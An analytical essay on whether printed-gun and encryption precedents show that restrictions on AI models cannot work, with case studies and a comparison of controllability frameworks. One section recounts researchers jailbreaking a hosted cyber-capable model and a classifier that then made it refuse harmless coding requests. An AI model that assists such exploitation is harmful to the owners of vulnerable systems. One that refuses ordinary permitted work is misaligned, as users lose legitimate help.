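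Hosted models are an obvious difficulty for this premise, since their weights don't circulate. Defenders of the argument can reply that the capability spreads whatever happens to a particular model. Howard expects rivals to train their own models or obtain existing ones through theft, bribery or blackmail, and Power makes a similar point with the example of Zhipu. This reply makes premise 3 stronger but less like the history of gun files, because copying a file takes seconds and no skill, whereas matching a leading AI model takes a well-funded laboratory, even if the work takes only weeks.

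The first three premises show at most that a ban will not stop everyone, so the argument also needs premise 4. Power's essay skips this step. It quotes a 2013 Homeland Security memo saying that a law against printing weapons "may deter, but cannot completely prevent their production", and treats this as an admission that control cannot work. But the memo also says that a law may deter some people. Whether such a law is worthwhile depends on how many people it deters and how much it burdens everyone else.

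Power's main objection to a ban is that defenders obey it and attackers don't. Howard worries more that if only a few companies and governments have full access to the best models, they could dominate everyone else. His objection doesn't depend on the history of guns and would apply even to a restriction that worked perfectly.

The conclusion also goes further than some likely supporters of the argument would. Howard favours rules on high-risk uses of AI, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and tighter security at places such as chemical laboratories. Kristian Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, opposes bans on open-weight models because copying weights costs almost nothing. But he thinks companies offering hosted access are often best placed to stop abuse, since they can see how customers open accounts, pay and use the model. A more defensible conclusion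 would be that bans on publishing or copying AI models will fail. The claim that rules on hosted access or harmful acts will also fail would need a separate argument.

### What makes an analogy strong

The argument from printed guns to AI is an argument by analogy. It notes that dangerous AI resembles gun files in certain ways and infers that a ban on it would fail too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for such inferences. The obvious rule, counting similarities and subtracting differences, fails because many similarities are irrelevant and some count against the conclusion.

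One of its examples concerns life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might also exist on Mars. Life was more likely on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, because cold makes life harder. The analogy therefore supports life on ancient Mars more strongly, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica.

The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the one being inferred. She also rejected an analogy if the two cases were known to differ in something essential. Scientists once used the flow of fluids to understand heat, but by Hesse's standard the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. According to the encyclopedia, her rules are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and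 suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, but they occurred together reliably enough to make the guess reasonable.

Paul Bartha's more flexible version has two conditions. In the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome. There must also be no critical difference, meaning that the new case is not known to lack anything essential to that connection.

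The argument needs premises 1 and 2 to connect the end of the ban to the copying of gun files. If the government gave up its case for political or legal reasons that had little to do with copying, we can learn little about AI from how the ban ended, however closely weights resemble gun files. Premise 3 holds only if there is no critical difference between the two. The most obvious possible difference is that a company can keep a model's weights on its own computers and sell access to what the model does, whereas a gun file is useful only to people who can get hold of it.

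In a review of Cronin's *Power to the People* for Air University Press, US Air Force captain Matthew Ormsbee objects that dynamite and the Kalashnikov were inherently lethal, while social media and 3D printing are not. How much this difference matters depends on which of Cronin's conclusions is at issue. According to Broekaret and Clarke's summary, she argues that terrorists adopt a technology mainly because it is cheap, easy to get, simple to use, portable and easy to hide. A printer can have all those features without being a weapon, so Ormsbee's objection does little to weaken that explanation. It is a stronger objection to the idea that governments should treat the new technologies as they treated the old ones, because a rule against explosives interferes with far fewer innocent activities than a rule against social media.

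How well an analogy works also depends on the strength of the conclusion it is meant to support. Often an analogy is meant only to show that an idea deserves further investigation. The history of gun files easily does this, since anyone proposing to restrict a digital file should ask what happens once copies are circulating. It gives much weaker support to Power's claim that such restrictions cannot work.

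### Nuclear material and banknotes

By contrast, governments could restrict nuclear weapons in the twentieth century because the weapons were expensive to build, difficult to develop and dependent on closely guarded secrets. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin calls such technologies "closed". She contrasts them with "open" technologies such as dynamite, which spread through ordinary trade and attract tinkerers and hobbyists. She uses "proliferate" for the spread of closed technologies and "diffuse" for the spread of open ones.

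Howard also objects to the word "proliferation" for AI models, because people normally say that they install or share software. He and Cronin agree that nuclear vocabulary fits digital technology badly, but deciding that AI is an open technology doesn't settle what to do about it. Howard concludes that people should share AI models widely, while Cronin concludes that governments should regulate more.

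AI doesn't fit neatly into either of Cronin's categories. Training a leading model takes money and scarce equipment, as building a nuclear bomb does, but once its developer publishes the weights, people can copy the model like any other file. Whether people find AI more like a nuclear bomb or a printed-gun file depends on whether they think mainly about training or copying.

Cronin uses nuclear history to show that control is sometimes possible, while Open Source Defense, referring to power stations rather than bombs, warns that regulation set nuclear innovation back by 50 years.

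Banknotes provide a more hopeful precedent for regulators, because many ordinary printers will not print them. This suggests that a general-purpose machine can block one harmful use without restricting others. Michael Weinberg (2026) accepts that the system may work for paper but argues that 3D printers are very different. People can build them from freely available designs, and most run on open-source software that their owners can change. 3D Printing Industry, in its account of his argument, notes that ordinary printers are largely proprietary and centrally controlled.

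If Weinberg is right, the deciding factor is who controls the machine after the sale. By that standard, a hosted model is more like the office printer, and an open-weight model is more like the 3D printer. Jennifer Spindel makes a related point in the discussion published by Law and colleagues. Alfred Nobel had no part in how people used dynamite after he invented it, but drones from the Chinese company DJI sent their location to the manufacturer at every launch. A maker who stays connected to the product can learn about misuse and may be able to stop it.

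### The case for acting before release

Some people draw almost the opposite lesson from the history of gun files, which is that the State Department acted too late. Its letter did little about the Liberator files, which were already online, but Defense Distributed was still holding back new designs more than three years later. The legal threat and the publisher were the same in both cases, and the main difference was whether the files were already public.

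On this reading, the fact that digital files copy freely is a reason for caution. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that releasing weights is irreversible, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that nobody can ensure every copy receives a safety update. A developer who withholds the weights can still publish them later.

Several proposals follow from this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for thorough testing before release and says that publishing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would close only the most capable of three tiers of models, because it accepts that open weights make private use, independent auditing and work on neglected languages easier. Özcan and colleagues, who also propose tiers, explicitly reject precedent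 as a guide to how open a release should be.

The gun history also shows a weakness in this reading. Defense Distributed held back its new files, but other designers published their own. Similarly, one careful AI developer might achieve little if another soon releases something equivalent. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, says that open models had recently trailed the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. It identifies no workable plan for dealing with dangerous open models except something like global surveillance, and it supports neither that nor regulating open-source AI today.

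Holding back a release still gains time, but the value of that time depends on what alternatives are already available. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that a release should be judged by its "marginal" risk, meaning how much it raises or lowers the danger compared with existing alternatives. By this standard, caution matters most for the first open model with a dangerous new ability and very little once many other open models have it.

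Acting early also requires someone to recognise the danger in time. That was easy with the Liberator, which was obviously a gun, but the dangers of an AI model may be less obvious. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that later improvements can make a published model much more capable than it was when its developer tested it. The paper gives this as a further reason not to publish, but it also means that a model could pass every test and still turn out to be dangerous.

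Howard would dispute that waiting is the reversible choice. He thinks rules on developing AI could concentrate so much power in a few companies and governments that the effects might be impossible to undo. If he is right, restricting AI models too early may be as hard to reverse as publishing them too soon.

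## Why bans lapse

The argument from printed guns begins with the premise that the US ban on publishing gun files lapsed because the government could not enforce it. A ban lapses when it loses practical force, and it is enforceable to the extent that the authorities can detect and stop breaches. Governments drop some bans for reasons unrelated to breaches, so a ban's end is weak evidence that nobody could enforce it.

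### How a ban can end

Some laws expire on a set date unless the legislature renews them, even if everyone has obeyed them. An expiry shows mainly that the law's supporters lacked the votes or the interest to renew it. Widespread evasion may have discouraged them, but if so, it should be visible in seizures or court records from before the law expired.

A government can also give up a ban by settling a lawsuit or by withdrawing the rule, often after an election. The State Department was winning in court when it settled with Defense Distributed in 2018, and copying of the gun files was no worse that April than before. The department had become less willing to fight the case, so the settlement is a poor example of a ban lapsing because the technology could not be controlled.

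When a court strikes down a ban, it usually rules on the government's powers or procedure. Judge O'Connor, for example, ruled against ATF's kit rule partly because it was vague. Major online kit sellers had already shut down by then, so the rule was having an effect. A legal flaw can also make a ban less effective, though, since a vague rule is harder to enforce.

Sometimes a ban formally ends but another rule keeps a restriction in place. In 2020, the government ordered the transfer of gun files from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which ended State's control but left a licence requirement. A replacement can still indicate a problem if the new rule covers much less than the old one.

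A ban can also end because its target has done what the government wanted, which is evidence that the ban worked. For example, a carmaker that fixes a fault may be allowed to sell the car again.

Neglect is the closest fit for the idea that some bans lapse. The rule stays on the books, but people break it and the authorities do little. The federal rule against posting gun files without a licence may be an example, since Everytown complains that people post them freely. But officials may neglect a rule either because enforcement is hopeless or because they have other priorities. Telling which would require knowing how often they tried to enforce it and what happened when they did.

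### Encryption in the 1990s

The fight over encryption software is the best-known precedent for the premise. The Open Source Defense reader who expects locally run AI models to escape control had it in mind.

Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys, so the American version had 2<sup>88</sup> times as many possible keys. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

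Free software got around the rule easily. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Foreign companies were also writing encryption software. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

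The large American software companies obeyed the rule, however, and it was expensive for them because they had to offer foreign customers a deliberately weak product while competitors abroad sold strong ones. If they could have ignored the rule, they would have had much less reason to lobby against it. Lawsuits added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, won in a federal appeals court in May 1999, although the court later agreed to rehear the case.

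The government relaxed its encryption export controls in stages, though some remain. President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. In January 2000, the department let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review, and let people post open-source encryption code if they notified the government.

This history partly supports the premise, because free copies and foreign products steadily reduced what the government gained from the ban. But the government could still enforce the ban against companies like Netscape, and the cost to them of complying was a major reason it ended. That cost is closer to the subject of the argument's fourth premise, which is about whether an imperfect ban is worth its cost.

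### The law against undetectable guns

The Undetectable Firearms Act has lasted much longer, although it is hard to enforce against someone with a printer. Congress passed it in 1988, after the plastic-framed Glock pistol raised fears about airport security. The Act bans any gun that is harder for a metal detector to find than a test object containing 3.7 ounces of steel. It also requires the main parts to show up properly on an X-ray machine. The original law was due to expire after ten years, but Congress renewed it in 1998, 2003, 2013 and 2024, and the current term runs until 2031.

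A person printing a Liberator at home could leave out the block of metal that made the design legal, and police would probably not know until they found the gun. The law has nonetheless been easy to renew because it costs the gun industry almost nothing. Congress set the threshold so that no gun then on sale would fail.

The Undetectable Firearms Act could expire in 2031 because a dispute over an unrelated budget bill keeps Congress from renewing it. If it does expire, whatever the reason, someone will probably blame 3D printing.

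### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export office, BIS, issued the first export control on the weights of AI models. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The rule exempted published weights because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would smuggle a model when they could get a better one for free.

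Free copying therefore influenced what the rule covered, but it was not why the rule ended. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole framework, which also capped chip exports to many countries, and told officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's explanation that the framework had "stifled American innovation". As a result, nobody learned whether companies would have obeyed the control on weights.

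The withdrawal also left Commerce with no category for AI models on its control list. When the department wanted to restrict two models a year later, it had to use a different legal tool.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are hosted and share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who would use it to defend their systems.

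Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to jailbreak Fable. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

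On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the government told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes, but the company did not. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before making either model available to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Failure to comply could bring civil and criminal penalties. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a transaction. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home country. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access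 to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to shut off the models for everyone to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks described it as making a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

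They also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. Sacks said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), an official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source close to the company told the same outlet that officials had given no details in their first call and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Most of these claims come from anonymous sources or people with a stake in the dispute, and the public record doesn't settle them.

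Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick allowed it to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

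*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms. Anthropic agreed to actively look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most capable new models. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also made Fable refuse harmless coding requests more often.

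### Why the order lasted 18 days

The order seems to have ended mainly because the government got enough of what it wanted. As early as 12 June, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could happen within weeks. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited a new BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong hands.

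The government may have settled for less than it first demanded. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Anthropic provided a fix for one bypass technique and made a set of promises. Some outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that this is analysis, not the official explanation.

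The order was also legally weak. The Harvard Law Review argues that a user who sends a question and receives an answer never obtains the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that the model has been exported. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, though no court had ordered the government to lift them.

Anthropic complied with the order within five hours by excluding everyone, including Americans. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the free-market think tank R Street, makes the strongest case that the order was unenforceable, calling compliance "completely impossible" for Anthropic. It argues that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track. Users can hide their location, and an American could pass the model's answers to a foreigner. This is a good objection to the rule as written, which would have let Americans keep using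 the models.

Anthropic's obedience shows that a short-lived ban can be effective while it lasts. The episode doesn't prove that such an order would hold for years or that every company would obey one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to avoid an open fight with the administration.

### Did a Chinese model catch up?

Another objection is that the order was pointless because the same abilities soon appeared in China. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (28 June 2026) claimed that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, had "matched or approached" leading US systems in the abilities that justified the ban. Guillermo Power cited a Zhipu report from sixteen days after the order, apparently referring to the same model.

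Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had made GLM-5.2 available to subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. It reported no results on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The claim came from tests by two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry.

Semgrep asked models to find one common type of flaw, in which a website lets a user see someone else's data because it never checks who is asking. Its score combines the share of reported flaws that were real with the share of real flaws that the model found. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored between 28 and 37 per cent with older Claude models. Semgrep jokingly titled its post *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), but it tested neither Mythos nor Fable, and it warned that the result came from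 "one task, one dataset, one run". Cyber Security News then published a table that credited Claude Mythos with about 32 to 37 per cent, figures that Semgrep had given for Claude Code.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so it might have had an interest in showing a large gap. But Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

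The objection is stronger if it concerns only what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, so blocking Fable did little to keep that help from attackers. But if officials were worried about the full abilities of Mythos, they were restricting something that no open model tested at the time could match.

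The gap narrowed over the summer. On 14 August, nine weeks after the order, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests the model beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws, with a score of 84.5 per cent, but trailed it at exploiting them. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to work on safety. Semgrep's retest, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, found that the newest models still trailed the leaders but were catching up.

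Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The trend makes that forecast plausible, which is a reason to doubt that a permanent ban on such abilities would work. But the forecast doesn't explain why this order ended in June, when the best open model was still months behind.

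Chinese progress may also depend partly on access to American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry's researchers suspected Zhipu of training GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a practice called distillation. Zhipu did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, restricting access to the leading hosted models could slow their imitators but would not stop them.

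### The cases side by side

| Case | What the government restricted | Who obeyed | How it ended | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun files, 2013 | Posting certain files online for foreigners without approval | Defense Distributed; other people kept sharing | Settlement in 2018, which a court blocked; a narrower Commerce rule took over in 2021 | The State Department changed its position |
| Encryption, 1990s | Exporting strong encryption without a licence | Large companies; free software spread anyway | Loosened in stages, with the biggest change in 2000 | Lost sales, foreign products and lawsuits |
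| Undetectable guns, since 1988 | Guns that metal detectors or X-ray machines cannot properly detect | Commercial makers; home printing is hard to police | Still in force, until 2031 unless Congress renews it | Renewal costs the industry little |
| Model weights, 2025 | Exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models | Nobody had to yet | Withdrawn two days before companies had to comply | A new administration thought it harmed innovation |
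| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Access by foreign nationals | Anthropic, by shutting out all users | Partly lifted after 14 days and fully after 18 | New safeguards and promises, perhaps also outside pressure |

Evasion alone did not end the ban in any of these cases. It contributed most to ending the encryption ban, where the government could see that foreigners were getting strong products anyway. How long a ban lasts is also a poor guide to how well it works. Commerce's rule on gun files has been in force since 2021, yet people still post them. The June order cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users in one evening, but was no longer in force by the end of the month.

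The argument from printed guns would be stronger if it dropped the first premise and started with what happened while the ban was in force. The Liberator files spread quickly, which is direct evidence that the State Department could not suppress them, regardless of the settlement. But Defense Distributed also held back new designs during the ban, which counts against the argument.

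## What makes a technology controllable

The second premise of the argument from printed guns is that the government could not enforce its ban because people can freely copy gun files and use them with general-purpose tools. This premise concerns controllability, meaning how far a technology's features let a government enforce any rule about it without an unacceptable burden. Controllability is broader than enforceability, which concerns one particular rule. For example, the State Department could enforce its order against Defense Distributed, but not against everyone who already had the Liberator's files.

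Specialists in biological weapons, arms control and AI policy have each tried to explain why some technologies are easier to govern than others, and they consider several features beyond the two in the premise.

### Tucker on danger and governability

Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, edited *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012) to help officials decide which new technologies in biology and chemistry most needed rules. Michael Moodie describes the book's method in his review, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, published by the Arms Control Association.

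Tucker's team graded 14 current technologies as high, medium or low for both danger and governability. Danger depends on how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm misuse could do and how soon that might happen. Governability depends on how mature the technology is, how many scientific disciplines it combines, whether it consists more of hardware or of information, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread around the world.

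Only one of them, chemical microprocessing devices (miniature equipment for making chemicals), ranked high for both danger and governability. Sprinkle's *Innovation, Dual use, and Security* (2013), another review of the book, notes that a plant using these devices could be very small and give off no sign that a remote sensor would recognise. But the devices are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture and sell, which probably helps explain their high grade for governability.

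Moodie's main worry is that the grades are subjective, so an equally expert team might have set different priorities. Tucker also thought misuse would always be difficult to predict, especially while a technology is new, but Moodie replies that this is when rules could do the most good. In the case of printable guns, a rule on 3D printers in 2012 would have affected few people, but hardly anyone could have known that it might be useful. By the time New York passed one in 2026, there were millions of printers.

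### Vaynman and Volpe on telling uses apart

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine why rival states have agreed to limit some weapons technologies and not others. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain the difference. They argue that technologies vary in how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian activity (distinguishability) and in how widely the armed forces and the economy use them (integration).

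If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to catch cheating on an agreement to limit it. If the technology is widespread, closer access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. States can often work around one of these problems, but rarely both together. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology are all in it, and attempts to limit them have mostly failed.

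Long-range rockets had only a few uses, which kept them out of the dead zone, but they became easier to limit once military and civilian ones looked different. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans no longer needed inspections to tell them apart, and the two countries agreed on limits.

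The civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy, so a government can let inspectors in without revealing much about its other industries or its army.

By these standards a finished gun is fairly easy to regulate and a 3D printer is not. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe briefly rate additive manufacturing (3D printing) as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Their theory concerns rival states, so it needs some adjustment to apply to a police officer inspecting a workshop in California. Lawful and unlawful uses are still hard to tell apart, but inspection threatens privacy instead of military secrecy, because an inspector who wants to be sure that a printer makes only lawful things has to watch everything its owner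 prints.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. They suggest that states might do better to agree on behaviour than on capabilities, though they acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

### Sastry and colleagues on computing hardware

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by concentrating on the machines that AI needs. Developers build a model from data, algorithms and computing power, which people in the field call "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy once someone has published them. Compute comes from physical chips, and the paper argues that four properties make these governable:

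- Compute is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, with heavy demands for electricity and cooling.
- It is excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep other people from using it. Two people can share a file without either losing it, but they can't both use the full power of one chip at the same time.
- It is quantifiable. A regulator can count chips and measure how many operations they perform per second.
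- Its supply chain is concentrated. When the paper came out, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics chips used in data centres.

The paper grades compute high on all four properties. A trained model gets a high grade only for concentration, because few organisations can build a leading one. It gets a medium grade for excludability and low grades for the other two.

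Sastry and colleagues also describe how control over chips could weaken. Each year, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, and each dollar buys more computing power. Buyers can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use larger numbers of weaker ones. In the longer run, a country that can't buy chips has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain. Jeremy Howard suggested that owners of gaming computers could train a model together. According to the paper, this was not technically feasible in 2024, but nothing rules it out in principle.

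The paper answers that the best models should still need the most computing power, so regulators could keep watching the few organisations able to build them. This is more useful for tracking the leading developers than for containing a particular danger. A model skilled enough at finding software flaws to be dangerous remains dangerous after better models appear, unless defenders have fixed the flaws in the meantime. The paper accepts much of this, and suggests that control over compute may influence when people get a capability rather than whether they ever do.

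### Where the accounts disagree

The most obvious conflict is over chips. Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone, but Sastry and colleagues think AI chips are unusually governable.

Part of the explanation is that they are talking about different chips. Semiconductors are in cars, phones and washing machines, while Sastry and colleagues want to regulate only the powerful chips sold for AI data centres. They estimate that these were less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips produced in 2022 and a tiny share of all chips, so a rule limited to them can avoid affecting nearly all other chip users.

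Detection also means different things in the two papers. An official may easily find a large data centre without knowing whether it is being used to train a medical model or one that writes cyberattacks. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this and say that learning more would require the owner to monitor and report what customers do, which raises privacy concerns. Because chips are easy to detect but hard to distinguish by use, detection is good enough for a rule about who may have a large number of them, but much less helpful for a rule about how they may be used.

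Tucker differs from both in treating the speed of change as a criterion in itself. Sastry and colleagues treat it mainly as something that may erode the four properties. Vaynman and Volpe allow a technology to move between categories, as rockets did, but only after its visible features have changed. Tucker's emphasis seems right for AI, because a rule based on today's hardware needs can become outdated within a few years.

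A technology may be controllable in principle without anyone having enough reason to control it. In *Concluding Observations*, Elisa Harris pays more attention to politics than any of the three approaches does. She compares nuclear, biological and information technology, and ranks nuclear as the most governable and information technology as the least. She attributes this partly to physical features and partly to the fact that governments have dominated nuclear technology from the beginning and have known since Hiroshima how destructive it could be.

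### Seven features

These accounts and the history of gun files suggest a short list of features that affect controllability:

- The cost of copying is what it takes to produce another working example once the first exists.
- The number of suppliers is how many people or companies can provide the thing to a new user.
- Visibility is how easily the authorities can find the thing, or notice someone acquiring it.
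- Distinguishable harmful use means that an observer can tell a harmful use from a lawful one before the harm happens.
- Substitutes are the other ways in which a blocked user could reach the same goal.
- Lawful demand is how much people want the thing for legitimate purposes, and therefore how many of them a strict rule would burden.
- Reversibility is whether a supplier or government can take the thing back after releasing it.

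Substitutes get the least attention in the three accounts, though Sastry and colleagues discuss weaker chips. Substitutes matter a great deal for guns, because an American who can't get a gun file may still be able to buy a gun.

Lawful demand makes a strict rule more burdensome, but it can also help a regulator by creating established companies with customers and reputations to lose. Netscape, for example, obeyed the encryption rules of the 1990s because it wanted to keep selling software. When a product has no lawful market, everyone who sells it is already breaking the law.

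The table applies the list to eight technologies. The grades are as subjective as those of Tucker's team, and some would differ between countries.

| Technology | Cost of copying | Suppliers | Visibility | Harmful use distinguishable? | Substitutes | Lawful demand | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Very high | Few, mostly states | High with inspections | Partly, by level of enrichment | Plutonium | Narrow | Partly |
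| Gun files | Almost nothing | Anyone with a copy | Low | Yes, they only make guns or gun parts | Kits, ordinary guns, other designs | Small | No |
| 3D printers | Low | Many | Low | Rarely | Milling machines, kits | Large | Hardly |
| Ammunition | Moderate | Many shops, fewer factories | High at sale, low afterwards | Rarely | Existing stocks, home loading | Large in the US | Hardly, but users run out |
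| Advanced AI chips | Very high | Very few makers | High in large data centres | Rarely | Weaker or rented chips | Large, mostly companies | Partly |
| Synthetic DNA | Moderate and falling | Many companies | High if suppliers check orders | Partly, for known sequences | In-house synthesis | Large | No |
| Hosted models | High while the weights stay private | Few at the frontier | High to the provider | Sometimes | Rival hosted and open models | Very large | Yes, for access |
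| Open-weight models | Almost nothing | Few developers, anyone can share | Low | Rarely | Other open models | Very large | No |

No single feature makes a technology controllable. Gun files have a distinguishable use, since an expert who opens a file for a pistol frame can see what it is for. They also have little lawful demand compared with printers. But these features don't help much if anyone can send a copy to anyone else. The same uranium enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, yet governments have kept reasonably good control of enriched uranium because it is expensive, scarce and traceable.

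The premise is therefore right that free copying and general-purpose tools make control difficult, but it leaves out that a government unable to control a file may be able to control something else the user needs. It also doesn't distinguish between hosted and open-weight AI models, which differ on almost every feature that matters most for controlling gun files.

The same weights can go from hosted to open, so a hosted model is controllable only while its provider keeps them secure. If a thief steals the weights and posts them online, the copies are as hard to recall as those of any published model. Sastry and colleagues list hacking and insider espionage among the ways this could happen. Gun files never required this security because their designers wanted to publish them.

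Synthetic DNA is harder to classify as either hardware or information. It stores information, as a computer file does, but a laboratory needs the physical molecule to make anything with it. Sprinkle reports that Alexander Kelle, a contributor to Tucker's book, objected to the two categories for this reason. People can email a genetic sequence as easily as a gun file, but most still have to order the molecule from a company, which can read the order. This makes the molecule much easier to control than the sequence alone.

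Ammunition is difficult to control for another reason. Nobody can tell from a box of cartridges whether the buyer will use it at a shooting range or in a robbery, so rules have to depend on whether the law bars that person from having ammunition. Export rules for AI chips also depend largely on the country and the buyer, because officials can't reliably see what the chips compute.

### Materials instead of information

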